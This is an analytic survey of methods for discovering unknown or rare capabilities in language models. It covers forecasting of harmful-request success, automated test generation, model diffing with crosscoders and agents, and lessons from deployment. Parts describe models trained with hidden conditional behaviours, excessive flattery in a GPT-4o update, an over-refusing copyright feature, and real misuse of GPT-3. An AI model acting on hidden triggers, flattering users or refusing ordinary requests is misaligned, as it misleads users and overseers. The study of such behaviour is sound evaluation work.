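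Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a wider set of tests with four models, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

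In most of these tests the behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. They correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. They did not study what happens when users start sending different kinds of request, and they note that attackers adapt.

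Other researchers are trying to measure even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the final group shows the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Using as few as 200 trials, they estimated how often 12 models produce extremely long responses. But the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating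 the estimates as rates in real use.

### Why ability categories are harder to count

None of these methods can count unknown categories of ability, partly because the estimates depend on a rule for telling kinds apart. An evaluator who treats each of BIG-bench's 204 tasks as its own kind has 204 kinds seen once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 204/204, or 100%. Another evaluator might sort the same tasks into ten broad subjects with several tasks each. No subject appears only once, so the estimate is zero. Biologists also dispute how to define a species, but they can sort specimens into an established classification, and no such classification exists for abilities. Even grouping similar sentences is difficult. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping texts by shared words keeps paraphrases apart, which increases the number of kinds seen once and so inflates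 the estimate.

The formulas also assume random draws from a source that stays the same. BIG-bench's tasks were not a random sample, because volunteers chose what to submit. The source changes when a developer retrains a model or gives it a new tool. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) make this point about AI systems that learn from their own discoveries. They argue that the Good-Turing estimate measures the variety in one batch of outputs, not how much valid knowledge the system has yet to discover.

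Abilities may also appear in groups. Eriksson gives the example of animals that all live in one cave, so explorers find either all of them or none. No formula can predict the size of such a find. Step-by-step prompting was a little like this, since one change in how people asked questions improved results on many kinds of task at once.

Evaluators must also recognise a new kind when it appears. KnowSum could check theorems against reference works, but no reference work lists abilities that nobody has thought of. Automated checks become less useful as discoveries become rarer. If one output in 10,000 shows something new and a checker wrongly flags one in 100 of the rest, about 99% of its alerts will be false.

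The most serious problem is that the Good-Turing estimate cannot account for abilities that the test prompts can never trigger. Suppose a model has 1,000 rare abilities, each of which appears in one response in a million. After 100,000 responses, about 90 of them will have appeared exactly once, and the estimate will correctly indicate that more remain. Now suppose the model has another 1,000 abilities that require a photograph, and every test prompt is plain text. These abilities have zero probability of appearing, so the estimate would be the same whether the model had none of them or a million.

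Evaluators can get some idea of how narrow a set of prompts is by trying a different set. If they estimate that 0.1% of further responses to the first set would show something new, but a fifth of the responses to the second set do, then the first set missed a great deal. This check works only for sources of prompts that somebody has thought to try. The same limit applies when AI models invent the tests, because a falling rate of new tasks may only reflect the limits of what the model can generate.

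## Experiments in which AI models invent the tests

Language models can write test questions much faster than people can. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had models write the questions, while people chose which behaviours to ask about. This makes it quick to measure a behaviour that somebody already has in mind. But to help find abilities that nobody has thought of, models also have to choose what to test.

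### How Automated Capability Discovery works

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a model make that choice. One model, the examiner (they call it the "scientist"), invents tasks for another, the subject, and the same model can play both parts. Earlier automated methods had mostly kept to one field, such as programming puzzles or prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This examiner can propose any task that fits into a written question and answer. The method repeats five steps:

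1. **Archive.** A program stores every accepted task. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating "Hello, world!".
2. **Proposal.** The examiner receives the code of an earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of others. It then writes a "task family", a short Python program containing two related tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule that gives 0 or 1. The rule either checks for an exact answer or has GPT-4o judge the response. The examiner sees how the subject does on a draft and can revise it up to five times.
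3. **Novelty filter.** Software turns a description of the task into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks have similar lists, and finds the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the proposal and decides whether it is "interestingly new".
4. **Test.** The subject attempts the task five times, reasoning step by step, and passes if at least 60% of its attempts succeed.
5. **Record.** The program logs tasks that the subject consistently solves as abilities, and those it consistently fails as failures. Both go into the archive and influence later proposals.

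### What it found in GPT-4o

In the main experiment, GPT-4o both set the tests and took them. After 5,000 rounds the archive held 1,330 new tasks, which Lu and colleagues sorted into 25 groups, including logic puzzles, musical composition, legal drafting and recipes. The run cost $450, about 10 cents a round and 34 cents for each task that passed the filter. According to the automatic marking, GPT-4o succeeded on all 41 legal tasks and all 32 recipe tasks, but only 55% of the 31 advanced mathematics tasks.

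One surprising failure was on a very simple arithmetic problem. GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12.

Lu and colleagues' most striking success was a logic puzzle about five houses, in which GPT-4o correctly identified from a list of clues who drinks water and who owns a zebra. They describe the puzzle as a new variant that they could not find online, but the clues in their appendix are almost word for word those of the classic zebra puzzle, which has circulated since the 1960s. The answer is also the same, so GPT-4o may have remembered it.

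Several other examples are doubtful too. In one supposed success, GPT-4o described a solid object from drawings of its front, side and top, but the object is 7 units tall in the front view and 5 in the side view. In another, the instructions were to write a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but GPT-4o wrote one in Ithkuil, another invented language. In a supposed failure, GPT-4o had to build a cipher from colour names but used animal names. Every task family contains two tasks, so the researchers may have printed the instructions for one with the answer to the other. If so, GPT-4o may have done nothing wrong with the cipher.

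Lu and colleagues also paid people who had used language models to check a large number of tasks. These people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They marked GPT-4o's answers as well, and the researchers compared their marks with the automatic ones using the F1 score:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of answers that both the people and the automatic marker passed, b is the number that only the automatic marker passed, and c is the number that only the people passed. The result was 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. An F1 score can be high even when the marker is too lenient. If people pass 80% of the answers, a marker that passes everything scores 0.89. Lu and colleagues call their F1 graphs "class-balanced", which suggests that they corrected for this.

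Agreement was lower on the tasks that people rated very difficult. People passed a much smaller share of answers as tasks got harder, while the automatic marker passed nearly the same share. But the people had at most two minutes for each task, so neither set of marks is very reliable for the hardest ones.

A list of 1,330 results is also too long for most people to read, so Lu and colleagues looked for a way to pick out the surprising ones. Survey respondents marked about 37% of the results as surprising, which was too many to be useful. The researchers then had the model predict what people would find surprising, but they often disagreed with its choices and eventually selected the examples by hand.

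### How much depends on the examiner

Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first testing a weaker model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and then using a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to invent the tests. They used GPT-4o to judge novelty in all three runs.

| Examiner | Subject | New tasks from 5,000 rounds | Share of rounds | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 |
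| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 |

The kinds of task stayed much the same when the subject changed, although Llama failed more of them. Using a different examiner more than doubled the number of tasks and changed their character. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4o examine itself three times from different random starting points, for 500 rounds each, and got similar collections of tasks. They call the result a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the table suggests that it depends at least as much on the examiner.

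At the end of the main run, GPT-4o was still accepting about 20% of proposals as interestingly new, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. That is very likely true, but the figure doesn't show how much remains. The instructions for the novelty check allow GPT-4o to consider a task's topic, its difficulty and whether the model being tested solved it, so a harder puzzle of a familiar kind can count as new. As with species estimates, the rate depends on what counts as a separate kind and on where the samples come from.

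Claude's larger collection has a similar problem. Nine of its 46 groups have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. Together they contain 633 tasks, 22% of the total. Writing a story about quantum physics probably doesn't require a separate ability. Still, some of Claude's groups, such as designing languages for alien species, have no obvious counterpart in GPT-4o's list. Lu and colleagues recommend using several examiners together, and their results support this.

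The two collections of tasks for GPT-4o have 71 groups between them, and none of the group names refers to hacking, persuasion or working out personal details about a writer. Individual tasks may have touched on these abilities. Well over a year before Lu and colleagues published their results, however, researchers had shown that GPT-4 could profile strangers, so it is a serious gap that the search produced dozens of kinds of creative writing but no group for profiling.

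### Choosing the next ability to test

Testing every ability an examiner can name would be expensive. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) proposes a method called ACE, which chooses tests that will also be informative about untested abilities. OpenAI's o4-mini first divides a broad field into areas, then divides those into abilities. For mathematics, it produced 10 areas and 78 abilities. It then wrote 8,529 problems, an average of 109 per ability, solved them and checked its own solutions.

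To decide what to test next, ACE places the abilities on a map. Software turns each description into 512 numbers and then reduces these to two coordinates, so that related abilities lie close together. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression estimates the subject's score at every point on the map, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that nearby abilities have similar scores. If ACE has tested only one ability, and if one ignores random error in its score, a common version of the method gives the uncertainty about another ability as

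remaining variance = s² × (1 − r²), where r = e^(−d²/(2l²))

Here s² is the variance before the test, d is the distance between the two abilities, and l determines how quickly their similarity fades with distance. An ability at distance l/2 from the tested one keeps only 22% of its original variance, while one at distance 2l keeps 98%. Testing a second ability close to the first would therefore teach the evaluator little.

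Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next test. The first is to test the ability with the most uncertain score, and the second is to test the ability that should most reduce uncertainty about all the others. They used the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and held back half the abilities to check the predictions. Prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both rules, but uncertainty fell faster under the second.

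The full set of scores also showed differences that an average would hide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini both did well overall, but Claude was better in linear algebra and differential equations, and o3-mini was better in geometry and probability.

This is a sensible way to save money when abilities are closely related, but it could easily miss an isolated strength. Suppose a model plays chess well and every other board game badly. After testing a few of the other games, ACE would predict with some confidence that the model is bad at chess and use its remaining tests elsewhere. ACE also chooses only among abilities that o4-mini has already listed. Afkanpour and colleagues hope to add new ones during the search by picking an empty point on the map and translating it back into words, but have not yet done so.

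Another way to build the list is to start from what people ask models to do. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a large collection of real requests, then had a language model arrange the labels in a tree, starting from a simple one they had made by hand. Their test set has 3,343 questions and 2,082 labels in six fields, including coding and role-play. This level of detail allowed them to find, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were strong at programming in JavaScript but lagged in C and Java.

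Real requests are a promising source of tests because millions of users will think of things that no examiner would propose. However, Wang and colleagues removed rarely encountered concepts to keep the tree simple. Any new use of a model is rare at first, so this step will tend to remove the requests that could reveal an unnoticed ability.

### Tests for agents with tools

Automated Capability Discovery tested single written answers of at most 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning, and its tasks could not involve using the internet or reading files. Models may therefore have been able to do many of the tasks they failed if those limits had been lifted. The method also could not find abilities that depend on tools or on many steps. Lu and colleagues suggest extending it to agents and images, and work from 2026 has begun to automate tests for agents.

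*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates tests for agents that use tools, such as one that handles customers' accounts and orders. It measures coverage as the number of different tool sequences the tests require, divided by the number of tasks. Ten tasks that all require the agent to look up an order and then issue a refund score 0.1, while ten that each require a different sequence score 1. The resulting benchmark was harder than the one it extends and covered more sequences.

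This definition has an advantage over "interestingly new" because anyone can count combinations of tools without relying on a model's opinion. But it works only for the tools in the test, and two agents could use the same sequence of tools for very different purposes, such as helping a customer and defrauding one.

*Tool-Genesis* (2026) also has a model write tasks from descriptions of tools, and penalises repeated combinations so that the model produces unusual ones. Another model rates each task from 1 to 5 on quality, realism, verifiability and stability. A task passes only if it scores above 3 on all four and the second model judges it solvable. These filters remove a lot of nonsense, but they would also remove a task that looked unrealistic because nobody had yet imagined an agent doing it.

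*AutoSciBench* (2026) extends automatic test-writing to scientific agents. It revises each task using records of agents' attempts, making the task harder by closing shortcuts and requiring agents to re-examine raw data or combine several kinds of evidence. This could help keep benchmarks from becoming too easy, although harder tests of scientific work won't reveal an ability outside science. *EvalBuilder* (October 2026) still calls automatic benchmark development "relatively underexplored". It has models write cheap questions whose results can help predict performance on expensive agent tests.

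The closest successor to Automated Capability Discovery comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, develop the tests and the models together. An examiner makes existing tasks harder, easier or different, depending on how many models solve them. Meanwhile, the program merges small models to create new ones, and keeps those that are good at different things. To measure the result, the researchers selected a group of models and calculated

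coverage = questions that at least one model answers correctly / all questions

They calculated this on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Eight evolved models with 7 billion parameters each scored 9.8% higher than a single 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, but the eight models also had eight attempts at each question. They beat one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model given eight attempts by only 0.6%. Across four families, the average advantage was 10.2% over the single larger model and 2.0% over the ordinary model given eight attempts.

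The method may therefore produce somewhat more varied models, but most of the apparent gain comes from having more attempts. The results also can't show whether the models gained abilities outside the benchmarks. The program discards tasks that none of its models can solve, which removes impossible tasks but also solvable ones that are too hard for the current models.

### Blind spots that examiners and subjects share

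All these methods depend on a model proposing the right tests. An examiner model is trained on human writing, so it will readily propose tasks that people have written about but may never propose others. Its training data also lacks information about models released after a certain date. Lu and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, nine months before the release of the Llama model it examined. They call Llama's failures new discoveries for GPT-4o, but acknowledge that people already knew small models had such weaknesses.

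An examiner can propose a test for an ability it lacks. GPT-4o, for example, could suggest proving an unsolved theorem without being able to prove it. An examiner therefore has a good chance of finding abilities that are familiar in people but untested in models, as most of the surprises in the case reports were. It is less likely to find something like subliminal learning, which hardly anyone had imagined and which requires an experiment on two models.

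Using several examiners helps only to the extent that they miss different things. If five examiners each had an independent 50% chance of overlooking a given category, all five would overlook it only about 3% of the time. But if their common training data caused all of them to miss the same fifth of categories, they would all miss that fifth plus about 3% of the rest, or about 22.5% in total. A sixth examiner trained on the same data would barely reduce this. A person with very different experience, such as a locksmith or a nurse, might help more.

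The examiner's instructions can create blind spots too. Lu and colleagues told the examiner to keep each task coherent and not to combine too many concepts. This makes tasks easier to understand and score, but it also makes the examiner less likely to test combinations of skills.

AI models may also judge novelty poorly. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) warns that relying on a language model for this can introduce bias and inconsistency that vary with the model. It instead places methods for building AI systems in a space of explicit design choices and measures the distances between them. This makes the comparison easier to check, but experts have to approve the dimensions first, and a new kind of ability might need a dimension they left out. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites recent case studies that found unreliable judgements of novelty in automated research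 systems, although it also reports that its own system made new discoveries.

Marking is hardest where a discovery would matter most, because the subject's answer may be better than any the marker could give. The marker may reject a answer like that or, more often in Lu and colleagues' data, pass a convincing mistake. Lu and colleagues reply that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is clearly true when software can check the answer, as when a program confirms the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, even if it could never have found them. The claim is much less true of a legal strategy or a plan for an experiment.

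Better instructions can also improve marking. Wang and colleagues had models compare several answers to a question, work out what distinguished the good ones, and score each new answer on those points. This raised DeepSeek-R1's marking accuracy from 57% to 70% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 60% to 75%, which still left a quarter of Claude's verdicts wrong.

Within a well-understood field, automatic marking can be very reliable. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 of ACE's mathematics problems by hand. Of the 159 solutions the automatic check had approved, 158 were right, but so were 14 of the 21 it had rejected. False rejections matter little if the aim is a clean mathematics test, but in a search for surprises they could discard the best finds. The reviewers also noticed that many problems for the same ability were very similar.

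Afkanpour and colleagues acknowledge that using one model to write, check and score problems could introduce systematic errors. They suggest using several different models and combining their verdicts statistically. This would work best if the models made different mistakes.

### Whether the finds include important new categories

Automated Capability Discovery mostly produced new questions in familiar categories. People already knew that language models could write stories, debug programs and solve riddles, and that they made mistakes in arithmetic. The new questions are still useful because a developer can run them on its next model and see where the results change. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method in addition to existing safety tests, not as a replacement.

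They do not report that any of their discoveries was later confirmed as an important category that evaluators had overlooked. Their paper appeared in 2025, so there has been little time for confirmation, and perhaps nobody has checked systematically. ACE's published experiment could not have produced such a discovery because it covered only mathematics.

Researchers could test the method on abilities that people have since discovered. They could have an examiner whose training data ended before September 2023 explore GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and see whether it discovers that the model plays chess well. They could do the same with GPT-4's ability to profile strangers, using an examiner trained only on text from before GPT-4's release. Several such trials would show how often the method finds abilities that later proved important, and how many other suggestions people would have to read to notice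 them.

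## Experiments that compare two models without a prepared test

AI models that invent tests still have to think of the right task. Model diffing instead compares a new model with one that people have already studied and searches for whatever differs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to the work of programmers, who check an update with a tool that shows them the 50 lines that changed rather than rereading a million lines of code.

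Comparing two models requires no list of abilities, but it relies on people knowing the older model well. If both models can profile strangers and nobody has noticed, the comparison will not reveal that ability, because it shows only how the models differ.

### Looking inside the models

When a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A model with 8 billion parameters might use about 4,000 numbers per token. A single number rarely means anything recognisable, because the model packs in more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks the list down into more meaningful parts, called features:

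activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern at a given token. The autoencoder learns patterns that reproduce the activations as closely as possible while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is strongest. One feature might respond to legal deadlines and another to mathematical vectors.

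A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder reproduces both sets of activations from one set of feature strengths. Each feature therefore has two patterns, one for each model. If its pattern for one model is zero, only the other model has the feature.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that only one model has, because a feature that helps to reproduce both models' activations reduces the total error more. Anthropic compares them to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", hiding the fact that English has no word for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by reserving 5% of the crosscoder's 131,072 features for each model. On artificial data with known differences, their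 design found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than older designs, but usually with more false alarms.

### What the crosscoder found

Earlier researchers had mostly compared a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models with different architectures, pairing Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web text and half from conversations with chatbots. Claude 4.1 Opus described the features and flagged potentially harmful ones for the researchers to examine.

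| Feature | Exclusive to | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen and DeepSeek | Pro-government propaganda | Franker answers about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | None that the researchers could interpret |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts to write out song lyrics, usually inaccurate |

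To check that a feature caused the behaviour, the researchers added or subtracted its pattern while the model was writing, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × s × d

Here s is the feature's maximum strength in the training text, and α sets how far to turn the feature up, or down if α is negative. They steered the two ideological features on 30 prompts each, and Claude rated the answers for ideology and coherence. The ideology ratings changed strongly in the model that had the feature and hardly at all in the other. This is good evidence that the features influence behaviour, although it relies on one AI model's ratings.

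They also tested whether each feature was exclusive to one model. They trained a separate, simpler translation between the two models' activations, used it to carry each feature over to the other model, then steered both models with it. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. All the features in the table scored 5, the maximum.

A high score for a feature is only weak evidence that one model has an ability the other lacks, because the other model may still have the concept. One Llama feature that also scored 5 made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably write about islands if someone asks. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about their main result, saying that Llama may have learned all about the Chinese government's positions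 even though it has no directly corresponding pattern for them.

They warn that most exclusive features do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screening that must be followed by other tests. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four, while narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. Anthropic says the method is "not a silver bullet" and that its researchers had not yet applied it to frontier models.

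Anthropic calls the Communist Party feature the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected the ideological features because of earlier research, and that only the copyright refusal was new to them. DeepSeek's model also builds on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so finding a similar feature in both models is not fully independent confirmation.

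Anthropic also suggests that the tool might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release. This is plausible but untested. In preliminary experiments, the tool had trouble comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself, which may be closer to what an update involves.

### Comparing answers

Outside researchers usually can't see a commercial model's activations, but they can send two models the same prompts and compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 real requests to chatbots. In the simpler method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "Model A uses more tables". In the other method, a third model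 reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder picks out the features that occur more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

Kempf and colleagues judged the resulting claims by five measures, using 500 further prompts for the first two.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of answer pairs to which the claim applies |
| Accuracy | Share of those pairs in which it identifies the right model |
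| Interestingness | Average rating by three language models, from 1 to 5 |
| Abstraction level | Average rating by the same models, from very specific to very general |
| Acceptance rate | Share of claims that an AI judge confirms on the answers that produced them |

Separating frequency from accuracy matters for rare behaviour. The researchers compared a Qwen model with a version trained on risky financial advice, and both methods detected that the second model gave harmful advice. One such claim was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the 500 pairs, or about 17. A single score based on how much more often one model shows the behaviour would give this claim the same score as one that applied to every pair but identified the right model only 51.7% of the time.

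The two methods did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and interestingness. The simpler method gave more general descriptions and usually had more of its claims confirmed. Both methods found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Neither method found the intended difference in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. Both detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's answers to their prompts never stated the assumption, and few of the prompts called for it. They conclude that no method based on answers alone can find a difference that doesn't appear in the answers. Their five measures evaluate only the claims a method produces, so they can't show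 how many differences it missed.

### Nearly equal losses, many differences

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared the probabilities that pairs of models gave to each word in about 80 million words of existing text from web pages, books, computer code, academic papers and Wikipedia. For each word, the researchers combined 768 numbers describing the word in its context with the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then found groups of similar words that one model predicted better than the other. The researchers kept only groups in which the typical difference in probability was large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described these groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded poor descriptions.

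This table compares the number of groups, counted from the paper's lists, with the difference in the models' average loss per word, calculated from the published perplexities (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss).

| Models compared | Difference in loss | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.34 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B and its post-trained version | 0.26 | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 0.12 | 13 |
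| OLMo 2 7B and 13B | 0.11 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | 0.005 | 45 |
| Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.002 | 36 |

The pairs with almost identical losses had the most distinguishing groups. The average loss is a weighted sum, so one model's advantages on some kinds of text can cancel out the other's advantages elsewhere. Llama was better at predicting tabs and opening quotation marks, for example, and OLMo at predicting line breaks in web pages. The chat version of Llama even did better than the original on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished them, despite having a much higher average loss.

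These results support the argument that loss cannot reveal unmeasured abilities. They show that two models with the same loss can still differ in ways a developer should test. The size of a change in loss doesn't reliably indicate how many differences to look for, let alone which ones.

However, six comparisons are a small sample, and the exact counts mean little because four of the 36 groups in the last row concern the same folder name in software files, and different training runs produce different groups. The comparisons most like those in scaling laws, between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, had similar differences in loss and the same number of groups, so they neither support nor contradict the finding. Most of the groups also concern punctuation, formatting and phrasing. They show that models with nearly identical averages can differ in many ways, but not that the average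 has missed an important ability.

The differences partly carried over into what the models write. Tjuatja and Neubig had Llama 13B and OLMo 13B write 500 texts each without a prompt. They then checked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, that their groups suggested one model would use more than the other. Six of the eight predictions were correct.

### Agents that look for differences

A fixed set of prompts may miss the behaviour that matters. In a 2026 research update on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an agent that compares two models by writing its own prompts. The agent starts from an everyday request, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, sends prompts to both models and looks for patterns. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers from each model at a time. The team instructed it to assume that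 the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence otherwise, and to report a difference only after testing it on new prompts. They ran the agent from 50 starting prompts for each pair of models.

When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The team also gave one model secret instructions that applied only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. The agent often worked out at least part of the rule, and was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. When the changes were subtler, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could see only one model.

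The agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is female. It reported several differences that seemed real when the team checked them, including shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model was an AI, but none of its reports mentioned the user's gender. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, not the agent. The training had also changed Gemma in many other ways, and the team suspects that some of these side effects were more noticeable than the intended change.

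This is probably true but not very reassuring, because a new commercial model will also differ from its predecessor in many obvious ways, and evaluators will want to find the less obvious ones. Kempf and colleagues used fixed prompts, but the agent could have asked what to wear to a wedding, a question that can bring out Gemma's assumption. It may have missed the assumption partly because it was instructed to stop once it had confirmed one difference. An agent that notices shorter answers in its first few turns then has little reason to keep looking. It might help to give each new agent a list of the differences already found and ask for others.

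### Whether any of the differences is a new ability

Most of the reported differences concern style, political values or refusals. The difference closest to a new ability comes from Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to the agent's report, the newer model could always write text of an exact length, such as 37 words or 41 characters, while the older one often failed. If the report is accurate, this is an improvement, but writing to a set length is a familiar task. None of these studies reports a category of ability that nobody had thought of.

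Style is much easier to find than an ability, because style can show up in almost any answer, while an ability shows up only when a prompt calls for it. If one request in 1,000 called for a particular ability, Kempf and colleagues' 1,000 prompts would probably include about one example, too few to form a group. Evaluators can choose prompts to bring out an ability, but only if they already suspect that the model has it.

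Looking inside the models does not remove this problem, because a crosscoder can learn a feature only from text that activates it. An ability that mattered for one token in ten million would come up about ten times in Jiralerspong and Bricken's training data. If a feature stays inactive for ten million tokens in a row, their software also treats it as dead and pushes it towards representing something else.

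Someone must also recognise which differences matter. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders reserved a total of about 13,000 features for one model or the other, and the instructions for flagging them listed harms such as censorship, deception and violence, then any other concerning behaviour. A feature for diagnosing plant diseases would probably have counted as harmless, and nobody would have examined it further. Google DeepMind had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair of models, which could also have left out an important ability.

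## Observation of models in real use

Anyone who compares two models still has to supply prompts that reveal their differences. Once a company releases a model, its users supply millions of prompts about whatever they are doing.

### Why users find what testers miss

Suppose that an ability shows up in one prompt in ten million. If a developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the ability at least once is

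1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. In a service that handles a billion prompts a day, the ability would appear about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30 million test prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it, and the service would get through that many in about 43 minutes.

This calculation favours the developer, because it assumes that test prompts are as varied as real users' prompts. A beekeeper, a customs officer or a fraudster will ask for things an evaluator would never think of, and each has different files, software and reasons for asking. Users also follow up on what they find. If a chatbot unexpectedly names the beach in someone's holiday photograph, that person may go on to test it with harder photographs.

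But an ability can appear without anyone noticing. The 100 daily prompts might come from 100 people who each see the ability once, and most won't know what earlier models could do, so they have no reason to be surprised. If one in 1,000 of them mentioned it publicly or told the developer, there would be one report every ten days, among thousands of unrelated complaints. Some people who do notice will keep quiet, such as a fraudster who discovers that a model writes unusually effective scam letters.

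How often an ability appears can also change quickly. If somebody posts a trick online that brings it out, it may go from appearing 100 times a day to 100,000 by the end of the week. The developer will then probably hear about it, but so will people who want to misuse it.

### What OpenAI says it learned from release

Iterative deployment means releasing systems in stages to learn from their use. OpenAI has described and revised this policy in public for longer than most companies, so its documents are a useful record of what one developer has learned from releasing its systems.

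The record starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld because it feared malicious use. The company released versions with 124 million parameters in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits. Four research organisations studied the models during those gaps. In August OpenAI said that their results, and its own observations of how people used the 774-million-parameter version, would influence its decision about the largest version.

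By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

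Nearly all of this came from planned studies of dangers that OpenAI had already named. The four partners were studying disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text, but people also used GPT-2 for at least one thing outside those topics. OpenAI's timeline for July 2019 lists DeepTabNine, a program that used GPT-2 to complete programmers' code.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let customers send it requests from June 2020, so it could watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation it had prepared for. These purposes included promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than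 it had expected.

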